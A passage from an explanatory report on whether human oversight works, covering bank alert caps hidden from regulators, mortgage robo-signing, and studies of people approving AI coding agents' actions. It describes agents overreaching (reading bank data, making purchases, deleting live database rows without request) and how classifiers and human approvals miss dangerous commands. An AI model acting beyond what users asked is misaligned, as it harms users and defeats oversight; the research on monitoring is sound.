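If the average of 95 per cent false alarms is about right, a typical bank finds something in one of every twenty cases it examines. U.S. Bank found something in at least a quarter of the sampled cases that it normally left unexamined. The two figures may not count exactly the same thing, but the difference is so large that the bank's thresholds must have been far too high.

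Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but they had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank instead stopped testing below the thresholds, because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to deal with. The minutes gave a different reason, that most of the suspicious customers below the threshold would eventually rise above it and be reviewed anyway. The employee who thought of this reason admitted that it came from a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason, partly because he knew that the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to read them.

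A new head of the programme arrived in July 2012 and soon ordered an end to the cap on the scoring program. In February 2013 staff replaced the cap with a score threshold chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly number then ranged from 380 to 610. The settings now included a threshold, as regulators expected, but the size of the staff still determined its level.

#### Keeping it from the regulator

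In 2008 the OCC recommended that the bank have SearchSpace independently validated, meaning that someone not responsible for the system should test whether it worked. In 2010 the OCC found that the person who had validated the system was also responsible for it. As late as 2013, the manager of SearchSpace wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign that he had reviewed it, assuring the colleague that he was not vouching for anything. The manager told him that outside auditors would cost "tens of thousands" and that "you are sufficient" until a regulator forced the bank to hire them.

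The bank gave the OCC documents in 2008 and 2010 that included its monthly alert targets and test results. But it did not disclose that staffing determined the targets, even when examiners asked how it managed alerts. The chief compliance officer told the officials hired in 2012 that the OCC knew about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it. He also deleted references to alert caps from a presentation they had prepared for the chief executive. The practice began to come out in early 2014, when the OCC assigned a new examiner who had previously worked at the bank.

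#### What the caps had missed

The bank then had to review old transactions. According to FinCEN, each of these look-backs covered six months, a fraction of the time the bank had followed the practice in question. Together they produced 24,179 further alerts and 2,121 reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. The look-backs on capped alerts and Queries accounted for 1,528 of the reports. Most of the rest concerned Western Union transfers by non-customers, which the bank had never run through its monitoring software.

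About 9 per cent of the look-back alerts led to a report, a much lower rate than in the below-threshold tests. This was to be expected, because the tests sampled the cases closest to the threshold, where suspicious activity should be most common, while the look-backs reached much further below it. A high rate in such a test is good evidence that the threshold should move, but a bank can't apply that rate to all the cases below the threshold to estimate how much it has missed.

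U.S. Bancorp accepted a penalty of $528 million, and the bank paid FinCEN another $70 million. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. It found that the bank had lacked the staff to review even the reduced number of alerts. By 2018 the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012.

More investigators would not have caught everything. In April 2011 the software flagged an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, whose illegal lending business moved most of its $2 billion in revenue through the bank. The analyst on the case sent the branch a list of questions, but an employee there wrote that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". With a 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without a report, before anyone had answered the questions. A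 person examined this alert, so it counts towards coverage, but detection failed because the branch employee did not want to upset a good customer.

### Cash App's backlog

The backlog of alerts at Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025). Block had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate and how many staff it would need to handle them. It had also introduced new monitoring tools, which raised more alerts.

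Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to recommend whether to file a report. Between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before an investigation began, and 129 days before Block filed a report. Some reports took more than a year, during which suspicious activity could continue. A backlog is still easier to fix than a cap on alerts, because the firm has the cases and can count them. By contrast, U.S. Bank had to reanalyse more than a billion transactions to find out which alerts its settings had suppressed.

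Block also limited the wrong quantity, as the fund's sell order did in the flash crash. Customers whose identity it had not fully verified could move only $1,000 in 30 days, but Block did not limit how many accounts they could open. One report to the authorities covered 91 people with 16,811 accounts.

Forty-eight state regulators fined Block $80 million in January 2025, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App* (2025), and New York fined it another $40 million that April. PYMNTS's *Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App's Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2025) quotes the head of the New York regulator as saying, "Compliance functions must keep pace with company growth or expansion."

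### Six hundred signatures a day

After the housing crash of 2007, the companies that handled US mortgages faced a similar surge in court documents. They responded by examining each document less, until many employees were not examining them at all.

In 23 US states and jurisdictions, a lender has to go to court to take possession of a home. An employee normally swears an affidavit that the lender holds the mortgage and that the borrower is behind on payments. Courts routinely decided such cases on the documents alone, without a trial, so they relied heavily on the employee to have checked the facts. The employee was in the loop, in the sense used for loan officers, because the case could not go ahead without the signature.

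For its *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), the inspector general of the US housing department, HUD, interviewed 22 people who had signed affidavits at the bank. Some admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day, which allows 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Most checked only that their own name was correct. The bank made the signers vice presidents of loan documentation solely so they could sign. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

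The signers told senior management that they could not handle the workload. In March 2008 management cut the time for processing an affidavit from five to seven days down to one or two. Signers were told by email that the documents would arrive by nine each morning and had to be ready by noon, and were encouraged to set aside 30 minutes a day for the task. They often had more than 100 to sign, so 30 minutes would leave less than 18 seconds for each.

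To find out how many people real review would take, one manager began a planned two-week study in which she and her staff read each affidavit and verified its contents before signing. Within a few days the backlog had grown so large that senior management noticed and ordered her to go back to signing without reading. Of everything in these investigations, this comes closest to an experiment, because the staff and the documents stayed the same and only the review changed.

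Wells Fargo was not unusual. A team leader at Ally Financial testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012). Bank of America announced in October 2010 that it had found no problems but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits, according to the office's 2012 review of that bank. In 2012 Wells Fargo, Ally, Bank of America and two other mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with federal and state authorities.

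The number of people who wrongly lost a home is harder to determine. The Federal Reserve and three other regulators reviewed about 2,800 files from 14 companies and published their findings in April 2011. The borrowers in these files were seriously behind on their payments, and the companies generally had documents proving their right to foreclose. Most of the unread affidavits were therefore probably right about the default and the right to foreclose, although the inspector general found unsupported or incorrect amounts at two companies.

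The regulators also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. Some of these borrowers had legal protection as members of the armed forces, had recently filed for bankruptcy, or had been approved for a trial plan with easier payments. The sample was too small to show how common such cases were, but they are the reason for having someone read each file. An employee who signs every file unread will miss all of them, even if nearly every other foreclosure is sound.

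### Does the software hide the judgement?

In 2010 the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger published "Technologies of Compliance", an article about what happens to the law when firms build it into software. Caroline Bradley set out his argument in a review for Jotwell (2009), before the article appeared in print. Programmers have to decide what the law means before they can code it. Regulators may have chosen a broad principle so that people would use their judgement, but programmers have to turn it into a rule. Managers may not fully understand how this changes the law, and regulators can't see the change because it takes place in private, often at another company. Bamberger recommended more transparency, regulators with better technical knowledge, and more room for human judgement.

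The law required U.S. Bank to file a report whenever it had reason to suspect a crime. But on a vendor's advice, the bank first set up its software to produce a fixed number of cases a month, regardless of how much activity was suspicious.

Block's treatment of bitcoin may be an even better example. Sending any amount of money to a wallet connected with terrorism is illegal. Yet with data from one of its two suppliers, Block's system raised no alert until the recipient's wallet had more than 1 per cent exposure to such wallets, and did not automatically block a transaction until the exposure exceeded 10 per cent. New York's regulator faulted Block for setting a threshold above zero without a supporting risk analysis. A customer or a legislator would have had no way of knowing that Block applied a 1 per cent tolerance to a legal ban.

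Bamberger's argument explains much less of what happened later. The staff who ran U.S. Bank's software understood quite well what it was doing. They measured what the caps missed and wrote memos about it for years. Some of them helped to hide it. The employee who ran the tests kept the real reason for ending them out of the minutes, and the officer who wrote the memos did not give the OCC's examiner direct answers. The chief compliance officer kept the caps out of the presentation for the chief executive. At Wells Fargo, both the signers and management knew the signers were not reading the affidavits. The main obstacle at both banks was the cost of more staff.

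Software made the decision at U.S. Bank easier to make and to accept. If a manager had told investigators to throw away every alert after the five-hundredth, somebody would probably have objected much sooner. A setting that caps the number of alerts has the same effect, but nobody has to throw anything away, and investigators never see the excluded cases.

The remedies are more convincing than the diagnosis, although transparency alone would not have been enough. The OCC already had documents showing the monthly targets in 2008 and 2010. It made progress when it sent an examiner who had worked at the bank and presumably knew where to look, which supports Bamberger's case for regulators with technical knowledge.

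In *Dialectic tensions in the financial markets*, Currie, Gozman and Seddon (2018) followed the use of one compliance system at eight investment firms with London offices over twelve years, before and after the financial crisis. They also interviewed regulators, firms and technology providers. They found that the software both helped and obscured the pursuit of transparency and accountability. U.S. Bank's history supports this finding. The bank's software settings hid suspicious transactions for years, but the look-backs could find many of them later because the bank had electronic records to search.

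### What automated screening achieves

Nobody could do this work without software. U.S. Bank's look-backs covered 1.7 billion transactions in deposit accounts alone. Reading them at one a minute would keep more than 14,000 people busy for a year. The software reduced these and about 900,000 other transactions to some 24,000 alerts, few enough for people to investigate. Dombalagian worries about such software, but he accepts in his essay for NYU that it can detect routine violations far more comprehensively than occasional inspections do.

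Newer software can also reduce the number of false alarms. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the research, cites a machine-learning model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51 per cent and detected 80 per cent of suspicious cases. A cut of that size would reduce the invented bank's 898 cases a day to 440, well within the capacity of its ten reviewers. But if cases kept growing by 5 per cent a month, they would pass the team's limit of 600 again in the seventh month, so the bank would still need a plan for handling the excess.

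*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) gives a more extreme hypothetical example, in which a system of fixed rules would raise about 533,000 alerts a day and a machine-learning model about 255. If each analyst spends 20 minutes on an alert and works six productive hours a day, the rules would require nearly 30,000 analysts and the model 12 to 14. With the rules, analysts would have to pick cases arbitrarily, much as U.S. Bank's staff did with 57,000 flagged customers.

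The model picks out the small group of alerts most likely to be laundering, so it is a much better way to flag fewer cases, but the paper does not claim that it finds most laundering. A bank that installed such a model would have even more reason to do below-threshold testing, because far more of its transactions would go unreviewed.

Figures on yield need some caution. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* acknowledges that banks keep their transaction data confidential, which makes it hard for researchers to repeat or compare results. A bank can also count only the suspicious cases that somebody has identified, so a model that detects 80 per cent of those may detect a much smaller share of all the laundering at the bank.

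O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without human help. If AI systems could investigate alerts as well as raise them, the number of investigators would no longer limit how many alerts a bank could examine, and banks would lose the excuse that U.S. Bank's managers relied on. People would then have to check the AI's investigations, including the cases it closed without a report. They could check only some of them, and the bank would again have to decide whether to set that number by the risk or by the size of its staff.

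## Do people who approve AI agents' actions still check them?

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act. A coding agent, which writes and runs software on a programmer's computer, may propose to delete a folder and wait until the programmer clicks "approve". The programmer is asked about every action, so coverage is 100 per cent by design. How well this oversight works then depends on the detection rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the programmer refuses. Psychologists have studied similar tasks since the Second World War, and their results give little reason to expect a high detection rate.

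### Missed signals in the laboratory

In 1943, Norman Mackworth began to study why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in equal steps and press a key whenever it jumped a double step. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for that long without making mistakes, a failure known as the vigilance decrement.

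The decline can begin within minutes. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) cites an experiment in which a fifth of the items people saw were targets. After ten minutes, detection had fallen from 97 to 93 per cent for high-contrast targets and from 95 to 83 per cent for low-contrast targets, which were harder to see.

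Their own experiment tested what happens when targets are rare. Participants watched dots travel along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen. Each dot was supposed to turn aside before reaching it, and participants had to press a button when one didn't. In one condition half of the dots they were watching failed to turn, and in the other only 6 per cent did. Each condition took about half an hour.

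In the first block, which lasted under two minutes, participants missed 29 per cent of the common targets and 40 per cent of the rare ones. Misses of common targets then fell to about 17 per cent, while misses of rare targets rose to 76 per cent by the final block. Each block contained only two rare targets, so the 76 per cent is a rough figure, but there was evidence of a difference between the two conditions from the fourth block onwards. General tiredness cannot explain the rise, because people who did the same task for the same time with common targets got better.

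Researchers disagree about why attention fades over time. Some think sustained attention uses up mental resources, and others think boredom lets the mind wander. Either could affect a programmer who has seen only harmless requests all morning.

Automation bias can appear even in a short session. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer aid that announced when something needed their attention. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

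In most of these experiments, people respond when they notice an exception. Someone who answers permission prompts instead says "yes" to nearly everything and holds back when something is wrong. The nearest laboratory equivalent is probably the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for every ordinary item in a rapid stream and have to stop themselves when a target appears.

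### One dangerous command

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measured the detection rate directly and published the result in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

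Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The command was a seeded error, and a bank could test its loan officers in the same way.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which an AI classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands.

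Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well regardless of session length. The drop among testers looks like a vigilance decrement, a decline in attention over time. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the command, and testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

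The low starting rate of 17 per cent is more worrying than the fall to 5 per cent. About five out of six testers approved the command even when they had answered few prompts, so shorter sessions or more breaks would solve only a small part of the problem.

#### What the person added to the check

The published counts also show what a person adds when the automated check is already running. According to Anthropic, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Testers approved 800 of those, so they refused the other 137 as well. Of the 116 commands the check let through, testers refused 6, and the remaining 110 got past both.

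| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone would have stopped 89.0 per cent of these commands. Also requiring a person's approval would have raised that to 89.6 per cent, or 943 commands.

A person with a low detection rate can still be a valuable second safeguard if they catch what software misses, but the testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 5.2 per cent of those, compared with 14.6 per cent of the commands it blocked. At their average rate for the whole study, 13.6 per cent, they would have stopped about 16 of the missed commands instead of 6. Six is a small number, but the difference is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The same features that caused the classifier to miss a command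 seem to have made it look harmless to people too.

#### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support a new default setting that makes the agent ask for permission less often, so it had an interest in finding that human approval works poorly. The study's design may be somewhat biased, but only a very large bias could explain the whole gap between 14 and 89 per cent.

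The testers' own code was not at stake, and programmers might read more carefully when it is. But people also tend to take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

A more serious limit is that the study tested only one kind of error: clearly dangerous commands, which a competent programmer can recognise from their text. An agent can also do something that looks safe but that the user doesn't want, such as sending a draft to the wrong colleague. The user can recognise this kind of error, but a classifier may have no way to do so. Six out of 116 is therefore probably too low an estimate of what people add across all the errors an agent can make.

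Anthropic also does not report how often the check blocked harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

The company found a similar pattern in real use. In May and June 2026 it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody assigned users to modes at random, and the two groups may have done different work.

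### When bad requests are common

People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the user's request. For example, the assistant tried to read recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget, and to buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

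Thirty-four of the participants had to allow or deny every action. They were clearly reading the prompts, since they blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Their detection rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, and the moving-dots experiment suggests one reason. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, so participants often saw requests they should refuse. Anthropic's testers saw only one such request, sometimes after dozens of harmless prompts. The two experiments also differed in other ways, since Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and the whole exercise took about 11 minutes.

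Some approvals may not have been failures of attention. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68 per cent of the overreach.

Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, but participants blocked only 53.9 per cent of the overreach, no better than participants who had to decide on all eighteen actions.

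In the other design, participants wrote rules in advance. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. When prompted, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions, or 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among those who decided on every action. The comparison is not entirely fair because "never" rules hid some actions, probably from the participants who objected to them most. Still, neither design provided evidence that people examine each prompt more closely when they receive fewer.

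Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, including the group that let the most overreach through. An organisation that surveys its reviewers about whether oversight works could therefore get a reassuring answer even when oversight is failing.

### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, but the rate doesn't prove it. People can fall into that habit, as a Citigroup trader may have done when faced with 711 warnings.

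Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer, who refuses only that request, approves 99.9 per cent. Someone who never reads a prompt has almost the same approval rate, 100 per cent, but catches no harmful requests. The real users look strict by comparison because they refuse 30 requests in 1,000, though many of those refusals may only mean that the user wanted the job done another way.

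Measuring whether people check requests requires knowing which requests were bad. The tester study is therefore much better evidence than the approval rate, despite its faults.

Users treat plans very differently. Claude Code can set out what it intends to do and wait for the user to agree, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans. This rate is also hard to interpret, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting one may just be a normal way of improving it. But people who approved everything by reflex would not reject so many plans, so Claude Code's users read what it shows them at least some of the time.

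A plan is probably easier to judge than a permission prompt, because it is about what the user wants, and the user knows that best. A permission prompt interrupts other work and usually shows a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it also authorises whatever code is hidden in that file.

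The same paper analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traces 105 of them partly to problems with the user's review. In 31 reports, the approval prompt had not given the user enough information to make a real decision. In 80, the agent had gone ahead on automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A few reports belong to both groups. People report accidents, not uneventful sessions, so these numbers cannot show how often either problem leads to harm.

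In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they wanted to know whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. They can seldom learn any of this from the text of a command.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Many users avoid permission prompts by approving commands in advance or switching the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, according to Anthropic. Nearly all of these rules were extremely broad. For example, a rule that allows Python lets the agent run any program it has written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. In those sessions, nobody approves each action before the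 agent takes it, and at best the user watches the agent and can step in.

Users move in this direction as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops, typically after about 45 seconds.)

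Anthropic believes that experienced users direct their attention better. Beginners who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Writing about his own work, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) similarly suggested that a key skill with coding agents may be an intuition for when not to review every line closely, though he said this felt "deeply uncomfortable".

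This reading is more plausible because a user who notices an agent's mistake a minute late can usually still fix it. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million actions by agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible.

The same figures could come from people who pay less attention. People who have switched off the prompts can no longer object by refusing one, so they would probably interrupt more even if they were watching less closely. Interruptions also have many causes that have little to do with oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder also notes that even experienced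 users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

People are also less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic looked at actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, but errors in them are harder to spot later.

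The agent makes up for some of this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions give people another chance to correct it, but only when it recognises that it is unsure, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

Both readings are probably true of different people, or of the same person at different times of day. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* watched an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. Risk is a good reason to check more closely, but when people check less because they are tired, the agent's work is no safer than before.

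The 1,053 testers were answering approval prompts, so their results provide little evidence about how well people monitor an agent that works by itself. A direct test of that would be to place errors in sessions that run without prompts and count how many of those sessions users interrupt.

### Who reviews AI-written code?

Programmers get a later chance to catch an agent's mistakes. In many software projects, a change reaches the shared code through a pull request, a proposal that others can read and discuss before someone accepts it. Many of these discussions are public on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, so researchers can study them without relying on the companies that sell agents.

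*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects. Of these, 61.4 per cent received no review and 22.7 per cent were reviewed only by other AI agents. At least one person took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9 per cent.

It is hard to judge AI from these figures alone, because many human-written changes are also merged without a review. In the projects where the researchers had pull requests from both agents and people, the difference in human review almost disappears.

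| In the same projects | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People in these projects were about as likely to review an agent's work as a colleague's. But 26 per cent of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2 per cent on human-written ones. Leaving out these instructions and other messages to automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments for every 100 pull requests by agents and about 74 for every 100 by people. Even these totals include remarks like "thanks" and "done", so they overstate how much people evaluated the work.

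Someone may have read the code even if GitHub shows no review. The programmer who gave the agent its task may have read the result before proposing it, and a project's maintainer can read a change and accept it without leaving a comment. Someone may also record a review without really checking the code. GitHub's records are therefore good evidence of how people discuss AI-written code but much weaker evidence of how carefully they read it.

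Reviewers who do engage with AI-written code seem to have more work per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers could easily absorb that increase if the number of changes stayed the same, but coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025, according to Anthropic's economic research. As with the banks' alerts, the total workload is the number of cases multiplied by the time each one takes.

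*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has already overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents.

### More output than anyone can read

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees were using interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce.

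*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Staff in marketing and communications would need 12 hours, those in finance and accounting 43, and those in engineering and research 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent 40 hours reading could therefore cover about 9 per cent. Much of the output is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to see, but the engineer still has to choose what to read and will miss any errors in the rest.

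Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents' work and building tools to see what they are doing. Its share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude rose from 10 to 22 per cent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, Fortune). The share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29 per cent. These figures are shares of sessions at one company, so they do not show how much time people elsewhere spend supervising agents.

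Hochstein's examples of meta-work from the report include an agent that sorts requests from other agents and an agent that reviews another's output. Setting up such systems is closer to the job of the bank's credit committee than to a loan officer's, so it would also be wrong to conclude that employees now check twice as much of the agents' work.

Agents spent 80 per cent of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, notes that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It matters for oversight, because a person can decide before an agent acts only if the agent waits, and a manager who regards that wait as lost output has a reason to want quicker approvals.

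Employees also have to divide their attention among the waiting requests, and they can't tell how urgent a request is until they open it. One engineer compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger.

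## How long does an approval last when the system keeps changing?

An engineer who can read only a tenth of what her AI agents write chooses that tenth from experience of where they tend to go wrong. A loan officer does the same when she looks twice at applications from the self-employed. But their experience comes from the system as it was last month or last year, and it becomes outdated as the system changes. An organisation's approval becomes outdated in the same way, because somebody tested one version of the system, on the cases of that time, for a particular purpose.

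### Three kinds of change

An update changes the software itself, so what reviewers know about its weaknesses can go out of date overnight.

Model drift, a decline in a model's performance, can begin without any update. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) attributes it to dataset shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same facts reach a diagnostic model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the district and bring different illnesses with them. A celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to see a doctor about a rare disease. A doctor who knows the model's old weaknesses can still underestimate how often they now matter, and she gets no warning because there has been no new release.

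People can also put an unchanged system to a new use, where reviewers have no experience of its errors. Banks do this deliberately when they apply an existing model to a new product, and sometimes without noticing when their customers' behaviour changes. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) warned them about both. With a general-purpose system, users may choose the new use themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

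A bank can't avoid these problems by refusing updates. Hatherley notes that experts usually recommend updating a model because its performance declines as the data shift. The bank therefore has to choose between a slow, unannounced decline and a sudden change that may introduce new errors.

### When a better model makes worse decisions

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, found that a more accurate version of a system can lead to less accurate decisions when the person using it has learned the old version's errors.

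Researchers paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The workers could not judge the objects themselves. They could either accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and break even. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who accepted every answer would also break even on average. To earn money, workers had to discover which kinds of object Marvin got wrong, for example blue squares.

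Each worker saw 150 objects and learned the result after every one. After the 75th, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. For some workers, the new version made errors only where the old one had, perhaps on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, it also failed on objects that the old version had judged correctly.

The workers whose new Marvin made no new kinds of error did better than before. Those who faced new kinds of error did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, until they learned the new pattern.

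A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and the old Marvin gets all of those wrong and everything else right. A worker who knows this pays for a perfect answer on blue squares and accepts Marvin's answers on the other 80 objects. The new Marvin makes 15 errors, either all on blue squares (a compatible update) or all on red circles (an incompatible one).

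| Version and worker's strategy | Marvin's errors | Errors the worker accepts | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, worker pays for blue squares | 20 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, same strategy | 15 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, same strategy | 15 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Incompatible update, worker accepts everything | 15 | 15 | $1.00 |
| Either update, worker has learned the new errors | 15 | 0 | $3.40 |

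After the incompatible update, the experienced worker earns less than someone who accepts every answer, because she still pays to check blue squares, which Marvin now gets right, and still trusts it on red circles, where it now makes mistakes. The combined accuracy of the worker and Marvin falls from 100 to 85 per cent, although Marvin's own accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 per cent.

The workers in the experiment recovered because they saw the result of every decision within moments. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. She could keep looking for the kinds of errors the system made last year long after it has changed.

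#### How often do updates bring new errors?

Bansal and colleagues proposed a way for developers to measure this before they release an update:

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. In the example above, the incompatible update scores 65 out of 80, or 0.81.

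They then trained pairs of models on real data about credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. In each pair, the first model learned from 200 examples and the second from 5,000, and the second was more accurate overall. But the two credit risk pairs scored only 0.66 and 0.63, meaning the second model was wrong about roughly a third of the borrowers whom the first had judged correctly. One pair for hospital deaths scored 0.40. Successive versions of a commercial product probably agree more often, because a model trained on 200 examples is a very crude starting point. The results still show that an update can improve overall accuracy while undermining what users have learned about when to trust the model.

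Developers can train for compatibility. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, $L$, which is a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty for new errors:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot D$$

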